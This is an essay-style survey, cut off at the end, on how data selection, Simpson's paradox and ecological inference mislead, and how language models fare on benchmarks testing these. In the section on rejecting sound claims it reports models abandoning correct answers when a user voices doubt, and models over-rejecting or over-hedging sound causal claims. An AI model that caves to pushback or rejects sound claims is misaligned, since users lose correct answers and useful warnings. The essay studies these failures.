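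The theory also needs to distinguish more clearly between two kinds of sample. Scholten and colleagues mainly discuss the text a model was trained on, and the model may have no information about where that text came from. A user who pastes a survey into a chat usually cares about the survey's sample, and it is fair to expect the model to use any information about that sample in the prompt. A model with many biases from training might still discount a volunteer survey correctly.

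As a remedy, Scholten and colleagues propose that before each reply, the model or a second model update a hidden record of the evidence behind the draft answer, checking for the five symptoms. Many models already reason before answering, so researchers would still need to test whether these particular checks reduce errors.

### The same facts with different coverage

The fairest test of the theory would keep the data fixed and change only the description of how they were selected. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) does this for conclusions that something does not exist. One question is whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The prompt lists some titles, none of which contains the phrase. The answer is no if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but unknown if it shows the top 20 results of a keyword search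 or covers only the main track.

The researchers built 2,500 pairs of prompts with identical questions and facts, in which only one version's coverage justified a "no". They tested three fairly small models, first with a plain prompt and then with one that stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Prompt | Overreach: "no" when unknown | Over-hedging: "unknown" when no | Both versions right |
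|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Plain | 37% | 22% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Rule and reasoning | 28% | 4% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain | 41% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rule and reasoning | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Plain | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Rule and reasoning | 25% | 5% | 71% |

With the plain prompt, all three models overreached more often than they over-hedged. Stating the rule and also telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt worked poorly for Qwen. It cut overreach from 27% to 13% but raised over-hedging from 13% to 31%.

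The averages combine very different results for stated and implied coverage. When the prompt stated whether a list was complete or partial, the models with the rule and reasoning got both versions right in 95% to 100% of pairs. When only the type of source implied it, they got both right in 6% to 15% of pairs. In these implied cases, they nearly always accepted a complete source as complete but recognised a partial one only 7% to 22% of the time. The models could evidently apply the rule, but mostly failed to notice when a source was partial.

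Results were similar with real documents. With the rule and reasoning, Haiku answered correctly every time when given the full title indexes of two conference collections, 98% of the time when given only one of the two indexes, and 28% of the time when given a partial selection of titles from both.

The figures for implied coverage may overstate the problem. The correct answers come from the benchmark's design, and the researchers do not report how people would answer, so some of the hints may be too subtle for careful human readers too. The results also do not show how the leading models would do.

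### Testing estimates about a population

Estimating what a population thinks is harder than concluding that something is absent. There appear to be few experiments that change only the stated sampling method when models make estimates from online reviews, volunteer surveys or health anecdotes. It is therefore largely unknown whether current models draw weaker conclusions about a population from volunteers than from a random sample.

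The email survey could provide such a test. Each prompt would report that 900 of 1,200 customers preferred the new design, and ask for the share among all 12,000 with a 95% range:

| What the prompt adds | What the figures support |
|---|---|
| The chain drew the 1,200 customers at random, and all of them answered | About 75%, with a range of 73% to 77% |
| The chain emailed all 12,000 customers, and 1,200 answered | Anything from 7.5% to 97.5% |
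| The same, and 15% of supporters but only 5% of opponents answered | 50% |

The two ends of the middle range come from assuming that the 10,800 customers who did not reply all prefer the old design or all prefer the new one. Neither extreme is plausible, so a sensible answer would be narrower, but still much wider than the range for the random sample. A model that answers "73% to 77%" every time fails to account for how the sample was obtained, while one that declines to give an estimate even for the random sample is over-hedging.

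## Group figures and individual cases: Simpson's paradox and ecological inference

Data can cover a whole population and still mislead. Official election results count every vote, so they contain no sampling error or selection bias, but they give only district totals, which do not show how any group of residents voted. Analysts with individual records can also go wrong by pooling groups they should analyze separately, or the reverse.

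### Why the kidney-stone result reverses

The standard example of Simpson's paradox comes from medicine. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, reported on 350 patients who had open surgery for kidney stones and 350 who had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation. They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. Keyhole surgery succeeded more often. But Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, set out the same results by stone size, and open surgery did better for both sizes:

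| Stones | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The result reverses because the two treatments had different patients. Small stones are easier to treat, with a success rate of 88% across both treatments, against 72% for large ones. They made up 77% of the keyhole cases but only 25% of the open ones. Each overall rate is an average of the rates for small and large stones, weighted by how many patients had each:

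open surgery: 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73% = 78%

keyhole surgery: 0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69% = 83%.

If success depended only on stone size, keyhole surgery's easier cases would have put it about 8.5 percentage points ahead. It was only 4.6 points ahead, so it did worse than expected from its mix of patients. A fair comparison applies each treatment's success rates for small and large stones to the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones. With that mix, open surgery would succeed in 83.3% of cases and keyhole surgery in 77.9%, almost the original figures swapped.

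This adjusted difference of 5.4 points is still subject to sampling error. Its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 12, so the study does not establish that open surgery works better. Cost matters too, and Charig and colleagues estimated that open surgery cost the health service £3,500 per patient and keyhole surgery £1,861. They also reported a 92% success rate for a third treatment, which breaks up stones with shock waves, but a reader would need to know the size of those patients' stones before comparing that rate with the others.

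### When to pool and when to split

It is tempting to conclude that the subgroups always give the right answer. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, argues that the answer depends on what caused what, which the numbers alone do not reveal. His invented example has 80 patients, half of whom took a drug:

| Patients who recovered | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
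| Group 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Suppose group 1 is men and group 2 is women. Men recover more often than women with or without the drug, and they are also more likely to take it, so the pooled figures make the drug look better than it is. The right comparison is within each sex. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, 40% would recover with the drug and 50% without it.

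Now suppose that patients were randomly assigned to take the drug or not, and that group 1 had low blood pressure after treatment and group 2 had high blood pressure. The drug seems to lower blood pressure, since 30 of the 40 patients who took it were in group 1, compared with 10 of the 40 who did not. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure leaves out this benefit but still includes whatever harm the drug does in other ways. The pooled figures are now the right ones to use, and the drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50%.

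The first story seems paradoxical because no drug could harm both men and women and yet help people in general. Pearl states this as a theorem: an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall, provided the action does not change the subgroups' relative sizes. That condition holds when the subgroups are men and women, because a drug cannot change how many patients are men, but it can fail when patients are grouped by blood pressure, which a drug can change.

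Asking whether the splitting variable is a cause or a consequence of treatment settles many cases, but not all. Suppose we split patients by whether they attended a health check before treatment. People who live near the hospital are more likely to attend and to get the new drug. Frail people are also more likely to attend, but less likely to recover. Among those who attended, people from far away are more often frail (an instance of Berkson's paradox), which makes the drug look better than it is. Splitting by attendance therefore creates a bias that the pooled data do not have, even though attendance is not a consequence of treatment.

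Pearl's back-door criterion is a general rule for choosing a variable to split the data by in such cases. The analyst draws a diagram of which factors influence which, then checks two conditions. The variable must not be an effect of the treatment, and it must block every misleading route between treatment and outcome that runs through a cause of the treatment. Stone size seems to meet the first condition, since patients had their stones before surgery. It fails the second if the two groups of patients also differed in other ways that affected their recovery, and in that case neither the pooled figures nor the subgroup figures give the right answer.

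Adjusting for more variables does not guarantee a more accurate conclusion. In one of Pearl's illustrations, students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades than non-smokers of the same age, and higher grades than non-smokers of the same age and parental income. Dai and Wang (2025), in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, proved that the conclusion can reverse with each added factor, for any number of factors. They infer that an effect cannot be reliably estimated in such a case. This is true for someone who has only the numbers, but someone who also knows what causes what can work out which comparison to trust.

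A test of whether a model understands the paradox could therefore change only the labels. If the model received Pearl's table twice, once with the groups labelled by sex and once by blood pressure after treatment, the correct recommendation would reverse. A model that had learned from textbooks to trust the subgroups would get the second version wrong. Published examples, such as the kidney stones or the Dutch grant applications in the benchmark from *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, make it harder to distinguish causal reasoning from recall because the model may remember them.

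### Correlations between places and between people

Kidney-stone researchers could split their data because they had a record for each patient. Often only group totals exist. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, showed how badly these can mislead, using the 1930 US census of 97 million people aged ten or over. He calculated the same correlations among individuals, among the 48 states, and among nine large regions:

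| Relationship with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Being born abroad | 0.12 | −0.53 | −0.62 |

Race was a much weaker guide to whether someone could read than the regional figure of 0.95 might suggest, since 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate. For immigrants, the regional and individual patterns ran in opposite directions. Regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, even though about 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States. This is probably because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate.

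The two kinds of correlation can differ because they use different parts of the data. A correlation between regions uses only each region's totals, such as how many residents were Black and how many could not read. A correlation between individuals also depends on how many were both, and many different numbers are compatible with the same totals. Robinson derived the exact relationship:

r_groups = (r − r_within × √(1 − η_x²) × √(1 − η_y²)) / (η_x × η_y).

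Here r is the correlation among all individuals, and r_within is the average correlation among people who live in the same area. Each η measures how strongly one characteristic clusters by area, from 0 if the same share of people have it in every area to 1 if either everyone or no one has it in each area.

A small change in the correlation within areas can greatly change the correlation between areas. Suppose r is 0.20 and both η terms are 0.3. If the correlation within areas is also 0.20, so is the correlation between areas. Lowering the within-area correlation to 0.15 raises the between-area correlation to 0.71, while raising it to 0.25 lowers the between-area correlation to −0.31.

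Robinson's own data on immigrants contradict his view that the correlation within areas is never larger than the correlation in the whole population, which would explain why correlations between areas tend to be so high. In those data, the correlation between areas is negative while the correlation in the whole population is positive. By his formula, this can happen only if the correlation within areas is larger than the correlation in the whole population.

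The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group correlations. Some papers on language modelling, such as *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026), instead use the term to mean treating texts by the same author as independent. Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot substitute for correlations between individuals. He did not show that group data contain no information about individuals, and later researchers have tried to extract what there is.

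### What the totals allow

In 1953 Duncan and Davis worked out the limits that follow from arithmetic alone. Suppose 60% of a district's eligible voters belong to group A, the rest belong to group B, and turnout is 70%. If a and b are the turnout rates of the two groups, then

0.6a + 0.4b = 0.7.

Suppose group A makes up 60% of a district, group B makes up the other 40%, and overall turnout is 70%. Group A's turnout is lowest if everyone in group B voted. Group B then accounts for 40 of the 70 percentage points and group A for the other 30, so group A's turnout is 30/60, or 50%. Group A's turnout is highest if everyone in group A voted, in which case group B's turnout is 10/40, or 25%. Group A's turnout could therefore be anything from 50% to 100%. In general, if group A's share of the district is x and overall turnout is T, the lower limit is (T − (1 − x))/x and the upper limit is T/x, with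 both capped to stay between 0% and 100%.

This uncertainty is not sampling error, because every voter is already counted. A district of a million people with the same percentages would have the same limits. The limits depend on the mix of groups. If 98% of the district belonged to group A, the group's turnout would have to be between 69.4% and 71.4%, and it would be over-hedging to say that group data cannot support a conclusion. If only 30% belonged to group A, the group's turnout could be anything from 0% to 100%.

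The limits are often widest for small groups, which may be the ones of most interest. *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a precinct with 100 Hispanic and 400 other registered voters, where a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes. Hispanic voters could have cast anywhere from none to all of those votes, so the candidate's support was between 0% and 90% among them and between 0% and 22.5% among the other voters.

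### Goodman's regression

Analysts who want a single estimate rather than a range need an additional assumption. Leo Goodman's method, also from 1953, plots turnout in many districts against group A's share of each district's population, fits a straight line, and extends it to an imaginary district where everyone belongs to group A. The height of the line there is the estimate of group A's turnout, and its height at the other end, where nobody belongs to group A, is the estimate for group B.

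Suppose group A makes up 20%, 50% and 80% of three equally large districts, and turnout is 50%, 56% and 62%. Turnout rises by 2 points for every 10 points of group A's share, so the line reaches 66% at one end and 46% at the other. Goodman's method concludes that group A votes much more than group B. But these turnout figures have other possible explanations, and each pair of figures in this table gives the turnout of group A and then of group B:

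| Group A's share | Overall turnout | Goodman's estimate | Same turnout for both groups | Group B votes more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 66%, 46% | 50%, 50% | 42%, 52% |
| 50% | 56% | 66%, 46% | 56%, 56% | 51%, 61% |
| 80% | 62% | 66%, 46% | 62%, 62% | 60%, 70% |

All three explanations fit the district totals perfectly. Goodman's method gives the first because it assumes that a group's turnout, though it may vary from district to district, does not tend to rise or fall with group A's share of the district. In the other two, a group's turnout does rise with that share, perhaps because campaigns work harder in districts where group A is large.

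How well the line fits does not show whether the assumption is true. Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015) explain in *Ecological fallacy and covariates* that the fitting procedure always leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the groups' shares, even when the assumption is false. They also give an example of how far off the estimate can be. Men are 20% of voters at one polling station, where turnout is 70%, and 60% at another, where turnout is 40%. A line through these points puts men's turnout at 10% and women's at 85%. In the underlying data, men voted at a higher rate than women at both stations, by 75% to 69% at the first and 50% to 25% at the second.

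In the 1968 US presidential election, George Wallace, a former governor of Alabama, ran on a segregationist platform. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) shows that he did worse in South Carolina's counties with more Black residents, but better in North Carolina's. Extending the North Carolina trend to an all-Black county would suggest that Black voters were among his strongest supporters. But in a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had voted for him. The usual explanation is that white voters supported him more in counties with larger Black populations, which violates Goodman's assumption.

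One remedy is to add information about the districts. If rural and urban white voters differ, for example, an analyst can fit separate lines for rural and urban counties, then combine the estimates according to how many Black voters live in each. The assumption then has to hold only among counties of the same type. Kuriwaki and McCartan compare this to adjusting for confounders in a causal study, and in both cases the analyst has to know which differences matter. Some adjustments also leave too little variation in racial mix to support an estimate. The share of a county's population that was enslaved in 1860 would help explain white support for Wallace, but it predicts the Black share of the population so closely that counties with similar enslaved shares hardly differ in racial mix.

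### King's method and its critics

In 1997 the political scientist Gary King published a more elaborate method in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*. It combines Goodman's comparison of districts with Duncan and Davis's limits. For each district, it first finds every pair of turnout rates for the two groups that fits the totals. In the district where 60% of people are in group A and turnout is 70%, these pairs form a line from 50% for A and 100% for B to 100% for A and 25% for B.

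The method then assumes that the true pairs in all districts come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0% and 100%, and uses the totals from every district to estimate its centre and spread. Finally, it finds the most plausible part of each district's line. If the other districts suggest that about 80% of group A and 55% of group B usually vote, the estimate for this district will be close to those figures, because they fit its totals exactly. Averaging each group's district estimates, weighted by the group's size in each district, gives its turnout for the whole area.

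Goodman's line can produce impossible results, such as a turnout of −5% or 110%, while King's estimates always stay within the limits. King's method also gives an estimate for each district. But it adds an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and in its basic form it keeps Goodman's assumption that turnout rates are unrelated to the mix of groups.

Freedman, Klein and colleagues tested the method on data where the true answers were known. They found its estimates far from the truth and about as inaccurate as Goodman's. The diagnostic checks that King recommended did not distinguish its successes from its failures. The neighbourhood model was the most accurate on these data. It assumes that both groups in a precinct behave the same way, as in the fourth column of the table above. Its accuracy here is little reason to use it in general, because it rules out the differences between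 groups within a precinct that researchers usually want to measure.

King defended the method in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), writing that the critics had misunderstood or misrepresented earlier research, his approach and their own results, and had refused to share their data and software. In *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference* (2000), a response to other reviewers, he argued that his method is better because it uses more of the available data. The critics answered in *Rejoinder to King* (reprinted in 2009) that his objections had little substance, and that group totals generally cannot determine how subgroups behave, whatever the method.

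Goodman's regression ignores the limits for each district, and using them often improves the estimates. But the limits do not show whether turnout depends on the mix of groups, and Kuriwaki and McCartan conclude that King's basic method needs the same strong assumption as Goodman's. In a simulation where the assumption held, the true rate was 50.8%, and the two methods gave 51.1% and 50.9%. Adding one unusual precinct raised the true rate only to 53%, but Goodman's estimate was then more than 40 points too high and King's was not much better.

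Later tests against real records also found errors. Gnaldi and colleagues used individual records of who voted in a 2012 primary election in Palermo to compare true turnout by age and sex with estimates from polling-station totals. Three methods, including Goodman's and a later one by King and others, produced substantially wrong estimates. Controlling for each group's share of the polling station did not solve the problem, probably because age and sex had little to do with who voted.

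Kuriwaki and McCartan found that these methods erred in a consistent direction in two common uses. All of them tended to exaggerate the differences in how racial groups voted, and they also underestimated how many people split their vote between parties. The first error arises partly because estimates for Black voters depend heavily on mostly Black neighbourhoods, whose residents may vote differently from Black voters elsewhere. The exaggeration matters because lawyers use such estimates as evidence of racially polarised voting in Voting Rights Act cases.

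### Mistakes by people, and possible ones by models

Experts have committed the ecological fallacy in published work. Robinson listed well-known studies of voting in Chicago, women's votes and juvenile delinquency that relied on correlations between areas. He said the researchers were interested in individuals but had used these correlations in place of individual ones without saying so. His list shows that the practice was common among social scientists of the time, though not how often their conclusions were wrong. Better methods can also create false confidence. Gnaldi and colleagues suggest that the title of King's first publication on his method led some researchers to think the method had built-in protection against the fallacy.

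Pearl argues that the reversals in Simpson's paradox surprise people because they read statistical associations as causes. He considers a simpler explanation, that people are bad at the arithmetic of proportions, but rejects it because other oddities of arithmetic stop seeming strange after a few examples. He calls the surprise solid proof that people reason causally. That claim is too strong, because he reports no experiment that compares the two explanations.

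Language models could pick up these habits from their training text. Scholten and colleagues predicted in 2024 that models would confuse levels of aggregation, but noted that researchers had hardly tested this. A model that does well on other limits of evidence may still make this mistake. For example, weighing coin tosses correctly shows that it can count observations, but not that it can identify when district totals lack the counts it needs.

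Such a test would be easy to grade because the Duncan–Davis limits give the exact range of possible answers. A tester could describe three districts, each with 70% turnout, where group A makes up 30%, 60% or 98% of eligible voters, and ask for group A's turnout in each. A language model that answered 70% every time would be using the neighbourhood model without stating its assumption that groups in the same district vote at the same rate. One that cited the ecological fallacy and gave no estimates would be right about the first district, where group A's turnout could be anything from 0% to 100%, but wrong about the third, where it must be between about 69% and 71%.

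People rarely ask for a range in everyday questions. A user might upload a table of diet and heart disease by region and ask whether vegetarians have healthier hearts. The model would then have to recognize without prompting that each row describes a region rather than a person.

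## Noticing a fault in the data without being told

Most tests of language models are more like textbook exercises than like the data people bring to a chatbot. Statistics students doing the exercises in a chapter on confounding know to look for confounding. Someone who uploads a spreadsheet to a chatbot often doesn't know anything is wrong with it, so the model has to find the fault before it can correct for it.

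### Problems that name their difficulty

Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) give a typical example from the 2,000 questions they collected for *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* Before buying a large batch of cable sheaths, a company wants conclusive evidence that their thickness has a standard deviation below 0.05 mm. The solver has to state which hypotheses the company should test and explain the two kinds of error that are possible in a test. The wording already makes it clear that a test is needed, so the solver doesn't have to realise that a few sheaths could look uniform by chance.

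Models now do very well on textbook questions. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StatEval*, collected more than 20,000 of them, along with over 80,000 proofs from research journals, and have since added scores for newer models. On a sample of 1,000 textbook problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.8% and GPT-5.4 87.6%. Even the weakest of the eight models, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 75%. (The 90.7% listed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro must be a mistake, since it is higher than the model's scores on both undergraduate and graduate problems.)

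The research proofs were harder, and they came in three versions. The easy version supplies the earlier results that a proof relies on. The medium version also supplies them, but the model must prove them. The hard version leaves them out, so the model has to work out which intermediate results it needs. GPT-5.4 had the best scores, at 68%, 66% and 51%. Its score fell 3 points when it had to prove the earlier results and another 14 when it had to find them. Seven of the eight models lost more points between the medium and hard versions than between the easy and medium ones.

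GPT-5.4-mini graded the proofs and may have favoured the larger model from its own family. The scores are also probably out of date, because newer models are considerably better at proofs. Even a perfect score would not show that a model notices faults in data, because the hard version still states the theorem to prove.

### Taking the hints away

CausalPitfalls, the benchmark from *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, varies how much its questions hint at the fault in the data. It covers 15 challenges, including Simpson's paradox, Berkson's paradox and effects that differ between populations. For each challenge, the researchers wrote five versions of the question, 75 in all, and generated five data sets of more than 500 rows each. They chose the equations used to generate the data, so they knew the true effects.

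One data set records patients' age group, whether they took a drug, and whether they recovered. The drug appears to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. The easiest prompt includes an instruction to adjust for age, two suggested ways to do so, and a question about whether Simpson's paradox is present. The hardest includes only the question of whether the drug affects recovery.

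Ten models answered in two ways. In the direct condition, they read the raw data and could not use code. In the other, they saw the column names and ten rows, and wrote a program to analyse the full file. The researchers ran the program and showed the model the output to interpret. GPT-4o then graded each answer against a list of required points. The table describes the hints for Simpson's paradox, but the scores are averages across all 15 challenges:

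| What the question gives away | Ten models, direct | Ten models, code | o4-mini, direct | o4-mini, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The confounder, the paradox and how to adjust | 35% | 38% | 61% | 57% |
| The confounder and the paradox | 30% | 32% | 54% | 50% |
| That relevant confounders need adjustment, and what to report | 27% | 29% | 48% | 49% |
| That there may be confounders | 15% | 19% | 31% | 34% |
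| Nothing | 8% | 14% | 18% | 33% |

OpenAI's o4-mini was the best of the ten models overall. Its direct score fell from 61% with every hint to 18% with none, which suggests that it could handle these faults but seldom noticed them without hints.

Part of the fall has another explanation. The largest drop in the ten-model averages comes between two versions that both mention confounders, but the second leaves out the request for adjusted effects, measures of uncertainty and a justified recommendation. Several grading lists award points for items like these, so a model could notice the fault, correct for it, and still lose points for omitting things it wasn't asked for.

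The last step is a cleaner test because, for Simpson's paradox, it removes little except the mention of confounders. On those questions, o4-mini's score fell by 13 points when it answered directly, but by less than 2 when it used code. A model that can run an analysis may therefore depend less on such reminders.

Even with every hint, the models averaged under 40% (top of the table). This may be partly because the researchers capped answers at 1,000 tokens and, in the direct condition, the models had to work out rates from hundreds of rows without a calculator. Weak models also wrote programs that crashed. One chance to fix the code raised Mistral-7B's overall score from 8% to 18%, but o4-mini's only from 43% to 45%.

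Scores also varied by type of fault:

| Type of fault | Ten models, direct | Ten models, code | o4-mini, direct | o4-mini, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson's paradox | 31% | 41% | 47% | 76% |
| Selection bias (Berkson's paradox) | 11% | 17% | 36% | 48% |
| Both of these combined | 21% | 29% | 41% | 62% |
| External validity | 17% | 30% | 44% | 51% |

The grading for selection bias was strict enough that a short answer with the right conclusion would have scored poorly. In the hospital example, full marks required the model to identify admission as the source of the association between two diseases, state that the diseases are independent, propose a valid correction such as reweighting, and conclude that there is no real link.

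The benchmark is easier than ordinary work in one respect, because the file includes the column that reveals the fault, such as age or hospital admission. When Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 without such a clue, it missed most of the distortions.

### Whether a result carries over

A study can be right about its participants and wrong about everyone else. External validity is the extent to which a result carries over to other populations, times or settings. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points in robust patients and by 4 in frail ones. In a trial where 20% of the patients are frail, the average effect is

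0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.4 points.

In a nursing home where 60% of the residents are frail, it is

0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.2 points.

This is the same reweighting as for a survey with too many regulars, and it works only if patients of the same type respond similarly in both places. If nursing-home residents take other medicines that interfere with the drug, the 7.2 is also wrong.

CausalPitfalls has four challenges of this kind. They involve a teaching programme in two populations, invitations to a website in two periods, a drug whose effect depends on how ill the patient is, and a blood-pressure drug in two age groups. In the first three, using code raised the ten-model average by 12 to 25 points. In the blood-pressure challenge, it made almost no difference to the average (20% against 21%), though o4-mini's score fell from 29% to 18%.

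The grading may explain this. In the blood-pressure challenge, a model earns part of the credit for recognising that an estimate for a 65-year-old also requires that person's frailty, and for asking for any missing information. Code makes it easier to compare two groups, but it does not supply a question that the model failed to ask. Ordinary cases usually depend on such questions, because the user has data on one population and wants to know about another.

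### A drink's name and Dutch research grants

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* also describes two cases in detail. In one, the researchers generated data on 200 people's consumption of a drink, their health, their lifestyle and their awareness of health. In one data set the drink improved health, and in another it did harm. The researchers named the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" and asked three models to judge its effect purely from the data:

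| Name of the drink | True effect | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash based their verdicts on the name every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases, so its verdicts were, in Chen and colleagues' terms, invariant to the name but apparently also had no sensitivity to the evidence. Each model was right in two of the four cases, no better than guessing.

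These models did not change any of their verdicts when the effect in the data reversed, so they did more than lean towards what the name suggested. Outside a test, a name can be evidence, and it would be reasonable to want strong data before believing that a drink called UltraSugar improves health.

The other case uses real data from a 2015 study of research grants in the Netherlands, where men had a higher overall success rate than women. When asked whether the data showed bias in favour of men, every model tested drew the wrong conclusion, either attributing the difference to gender or invoking Simpson's paradox.

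Simpson's paradox could explain the difference if women applied more often in the most competitive disciplines, but the researchers found no such tendency. They calculated the odds ratio between men and women in each discipline and divided the logarithm of each ratio by its standard error. Without bias, these scores should follow a bell curve centred on zero, and they roughly did, with some disciplines favouring men and others women. Only medical sciences showed a significant difference. Even if no discipline is biased, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the nine will pass the usual 5% threshold.

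The data are therefore compatible with chance, but they do not prove that the process was fair, so a model that declared it fair would also have overreached. Memory may have contributed to the errors. The original paper's title states that gender contributes to funding success in the Netherlands, and a model that recognised the figures could have repeated that conclusion without analysing them.

### Old models and a model as grader

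The newest models in CausalPitfalls date from 2025, and several are small, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4o, which is also old, graded the answers. Three doctoral students in statistics marked 150 of the answers by hand, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum score. The gap was smaller for confounding and selection (8%) and for external validity (5%).

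These figures are reassuring about the large differences in the tables, but less so about the hardest questions, where the direct scores average only 8%. If GPT-4o's errors were random, they would largely cancel out over many answers, but the average gap does not show whether GPT-4o was consistently too strict or too lenient.

More recent models have found a real fault in a published study. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws? (2026)* examined a paper on software that recognises gestures for rescue drones. The paper had a data leakage problem, meaning that information from the test data had got into the training data and made the software look more accurate than it was. Several leading models identified the problem when given only the publication. This is a useful result because reviewers often miss such leaks. But a test on one flawed paper cannot show how often the same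 models would find fault with a sound one.

### Rejecting sound claims

A model that distrusted every data set would catch every fault. CausalPitfalls does little to expose such a model, because the researchers built its data sets around problems. *T³* (Chang, 2026) includes sound claims as well. Each of its 454 short scenarios contains a claim about cause and effect, which may be sound, flawed because of a trap such as confounding or survivorship bias, or impossible to settle from the information given.

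Chang scored sound and unsound claims separately. In the simplest group, all five models rejected at least 96% of the unsound claims, but some models also rejected many sound ones. In one scenario, someone strikes a match, friction creates heat and the sulphur ignites. Claude Haiku 3.5 denied that striking the match caused it to light, reasoning that oxygen and the composition of the match head were also necessary, but that standard would rule out almost every causal claim.

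A further test used 304 scenarios about the effects of an action. After the model had judged the reasoning valid or flawed, the user expressed doubt about the answer and asked it to think again:

| Model | Sound claims rejected | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after the challenge | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0% | 98% | 62% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 88% | 85% | 13% |
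| GPT-3.5 | 10% | 62% | 87% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 97% | 27% | 75% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 82% | 21% | 76% |

The rejection rates are based on few cases. The simplest group contains 50 scenarios, though Chang's margins of error assume 100. If half of the 50 claims were sound, the Wilson interval for Haiku's 60% would run from 41% to 77%. Haiku would still have a serious problem, but the interval is too wide to rank the models precisely.

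Frequent rejection also makes a model's warnings less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected every unsound claim and 40% of the sound ones. If half of all claims are unsound, 71% of its rejections are correct. If only one in ten is unsound, 22% are correct, because there are many more sound claims to reject by mistake. A user who receives mostly false alarms will probably start to ignore the warnings.

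The user's challenge contained no new facts about the scenario, so it should hardly have affected the answers, but Sonnet 4.5 abandoned three quarters of its correct ones. GPT-3.5 improved only because it also changed every wrong answer, and with just two possible verdicts, each of those changes produced a right one. Asking "are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to check whether a model has found a real fault. Most of the models held firm when the user instead called the flawed reasoning sound and added that colleagues agreed.

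### Permission to answer "ambiguous"

Some sound claims may have been rejected because the models had to answer "yes" or "no". Suppose someone judging a claim loses one point for a wrong verdict and 0.2 points for answering "ambiguous". They should accept the claim if they think it is more than 80% likely to be sound, reject it if they think it is less than 20% likely, and otherwise answer "ambiguous". Without the third option, they should reject a claim that seems 45% likely to be sound.

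Chang describes prompts with and without this option but reports no direct comparison, so the study does not show how many more claims would be sound with the option. Min and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-9B suggest that encouraging such answers reduces overreach but increases over-hedging.

Chang's hardest scenarios, about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, suggest that a model can answer "conditional" too often. Chang calls this paralysis. GPT-5.2 gave that answer in 92% of the 100 cases and correctly rejected only 20% of the unsound claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4-Turbo.

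However, the benchmark's answers are inconsistent about when hedging is right. In one example, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. The correct answer to the claim that the light would have stayed off if she had not pressed it is "ambiguous", because something else might have turned it on. In another, Bob presses a button and a machine beeps. GPT-5.2 gave the same reason for answering "conditional", and Chang counts this as a failure. The 92% is still too high if many of the scenarios have definite answers, but some of the answers in that 92% may be more reasonable than the scoring implies.

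As a remedy, Chang tested a procedure in which a second model checks whether the verdict follows from the stated reasoning and sends the answer back if it doesn't. After a failed attempt, the first model also has to list the variables, any confounders and its main assumption. Chang reports that this reduced the excessive hedging. But asking the model to list confounders also prompts it to look for them, which is the kind of hint that CausalPitfalls removes.

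### Where stronger models go wrong

Finding the relevant columns is now less of an obstacle than deciding what to do with them. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, built SDABench, a set of questions about data from five sciences, most of it synthetic, with answers calculated by program. They sorted the questions by the kind of conclusion required and asked each one in an open form and with four options. The table gives the share of correct answers on the synthetic data:

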